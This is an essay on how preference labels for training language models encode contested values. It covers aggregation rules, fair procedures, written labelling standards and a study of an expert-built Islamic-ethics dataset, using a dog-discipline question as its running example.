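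Gaps are probably uncommon in ordinary requests. Tan and colleagues accept that people readily weigh their values against each other in narrow contexts without sharp dilemmas, such as buying groceries or balancing correctness and length in a maths homework answer. A single score is adequate in these contexts. The pluralist's claim therefore applies only to a minority of prompts, although these include some of the most important ones.

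If there is a correct ranking, the label can be right, but it still isn't neutral. Choosing a true answer about vaccines over a false one also means taking a side, and few people would want a developer to avoid that. The third premise matters mainly because it affects whether anyone has grounds to complain. People whose view is false can't reasonably demand that the model repeat it, but those who weigh genuine values differently can ask why the developer's weighting should govern everybody's answers.

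### A fair way to decide

In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel proposed looking for fairness between people instead of neutrality between values. In his view, the main task is to find principles for AI that people could endorse despite their moral disagreements, which doesn't require proving which moral theory is true. Someone who voted for the losing party can still accept the result of a fair election. Similarly, the owner in our example might accept a label that favors the refusing answer if owners got a proper hearing in the procedure that produced it.

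Choosing the procedure is also contentious. Sorensen and colleagues give a family of rules for combining the benefits u₁ to uₙ that an answer brings to n people:

w = ((1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)).

The number α sets how strongly the rule favours whoever benefits least. At α = 0, w is the ordinary average. At α = 1, the formula is undefined, so the rule uses the geometric mean. As α grows, w approaches the score of the worst-off person. Suppose five people rate the pet answers out of 10. Four give the complying answer 9 and the fifth gives it 1, while all five give the refusing answer 6.

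| Rule | Complying answer | Refusing answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 7.4 | 6 | Complying |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 5.8 | 6 | Refusing |
| Worst-off person (very large α) | 1 | 6 | Refusing |

The ratings are the same in every row, so the rule determines the winner. A simple majority vote would also choose the complying answer. Most of these rules require knowing how strongly each person feels, which anonymous chosen labels don't record. The dog has no vote, so its interests count only as far as the five people care about them.

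Tan and colleagues argue that a model should follow standards suited to its social role, that the people affected should negotiate those standards, and that labellers should judge answers by them. They say labelling is already closer to this than the word "preference" suggests, because labellers usually judge whether an answer is good of its kind, for example whether it follows the instructions well, rather than whether they would enjoy receiving it. People with different values could agree on such a judgement, much as a referee can apply a rule they disagree with.

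Role-based norms could also reduce the need for one label to serve everyone. An animal charity and a company that trains guard dogs could set different standards for their own chatbots. The hardest case is a general-purpose assistant. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant doesn't pretend to know which of two incomparable options is better, respects the user's values and might refuse a request to harm others. For the pet question, respecting the user's values favours compliance, but avoiding harm to others favours refusal if dogs count as "others". Tan and colleagues think society must decide the assistant's norms collectively, and they don't claim to have settled them.

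Xu and colleagues instead want to preserve variation between labellers as an end in itself. They compare contested decisions to court cases. A divided court still issues one binding ruling, but it also publishes the dissents, which later courts can use. A dataset could likewise record one operative label along with each labeller's verdict and reasons.

Recording dissent alongside the labels would make them much easier to study and revise. But a dissent doesn't change the outcome of a court case, and if DPO trains only on the operative label, the recorded dissent won't change what the model tells the dog's owner either. Somebody who regards hitting dogs as cruel might want the opposing view recorded for accountability, but still hope that fewer people will hold it in future. Value pluralism doesn't establish the moral premise that the proposal needs, because there can be several genuine values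 without every opinion about them being worth keeping.

### Does a written standard help?

A developer who can't be neutral can still disclose the values behind the labels. Kirk and colleagues distinguish prescriptive labelling, in which detailed guidelines impose one interpretation and disagreement counts as error, from descriptive labelling, in which labellers apply their own interpretations and disagreement is a finding. They urge developers to state which approach they intend, and cite Google researchers who did so by basing their definition of safety on the company's AI principles.

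For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), seven experts wrote and selected answers over about a year to fit a framework grounded in Islamic ethics, theology and law. Its requirements include separating facts from moral judgements, placing religious concepts in context and acknowledging recognised differences between scholars. The experts rated models' answers as great, acceptable or unacceptable, and the researchers paired the unacceptable ones with better answers. The resulting dataset has 5,386 preference pairs on 2,243 prompts. An expert wrote the chosen answer in 91% of the pairs.

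In this dataset, "chosen" explicitly means that the answer fits the framework better. Sencar and colleagues don't claim to represent what Muslims in general believe, and anybody who rejects the framework can see why they might reject the labels. Avoiding a position can also count against an answer. The experts wanted models to acknowledge genuine scholarly disagreement, but they counted it as "normative evasion" when a model listed perspectives without addressing a question that the framework could answer. Under an Overton standard, the same list might be labelled "chosen".

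Even so, the written framework left a lot to individual judgement. The three senior scholars who led the work and shaped the framework compared the trained models' answers to 150 new prompts. For each comparison, they could prefer either answer, call a tie or fail both. Their agreement was only 0.142 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had also excluded a few training examples because reviewers couldn't agree on them, so the finished labels look more settled than the experts' opinions were.

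All three scholars favoured the models trained on the new data over the original model overall. When the researchers added only the example answers that the experts had written or selected, the new model won 51.3% of the judgements, against 14.4% for the original. The effect of the preference pairs was much less certain. A model trained on both the examples and the pairs won 28.0% against 20.9% for the model trained on the examples alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Length may explain part of the gain over the original model, since the new models' answers averaged about 340 words and the original's averaged 152. The study shows that experts can turn a written standard into training data, but it provides only weak evidence that the chosen labels themselves taught the model that standard.

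The low agreement suggests that a written rule may not make labels objective. Suppose a developer adopts the rule "Do not describe ways of causing an animal pain". The rule settles the pet question if the complying answer recommends a smack. If the answer recommends a spray of water or a firm tug on the lead, labellers have to decide what counts as pain, and they may disagree as much as before.

Written standards make labels contestable, because a critic can quote the rule, point to a label that breaks it or argue that the rule is wrong. For example, anyone could read UltraFeedback's scoring prompts and notice that harmlessness was missing. Where a company publishes neither its instructions nor anything about its labellers, critics have to infer the standard from the model's behaviour. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the makers of major models had almost stopped reporting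 labellers' backgrounds and training after 2022.

Publishing a standard lets critics see what they disagree with, but it doesn't give them the power to change it. An owner who thinks the rule about pain is too strict can write to the developer, but the developer can ignore the objection. Tan and colleagues propose that affected people negotiate the standards, which would address this if there were a fair way to choose the negotiators and represent the animals.
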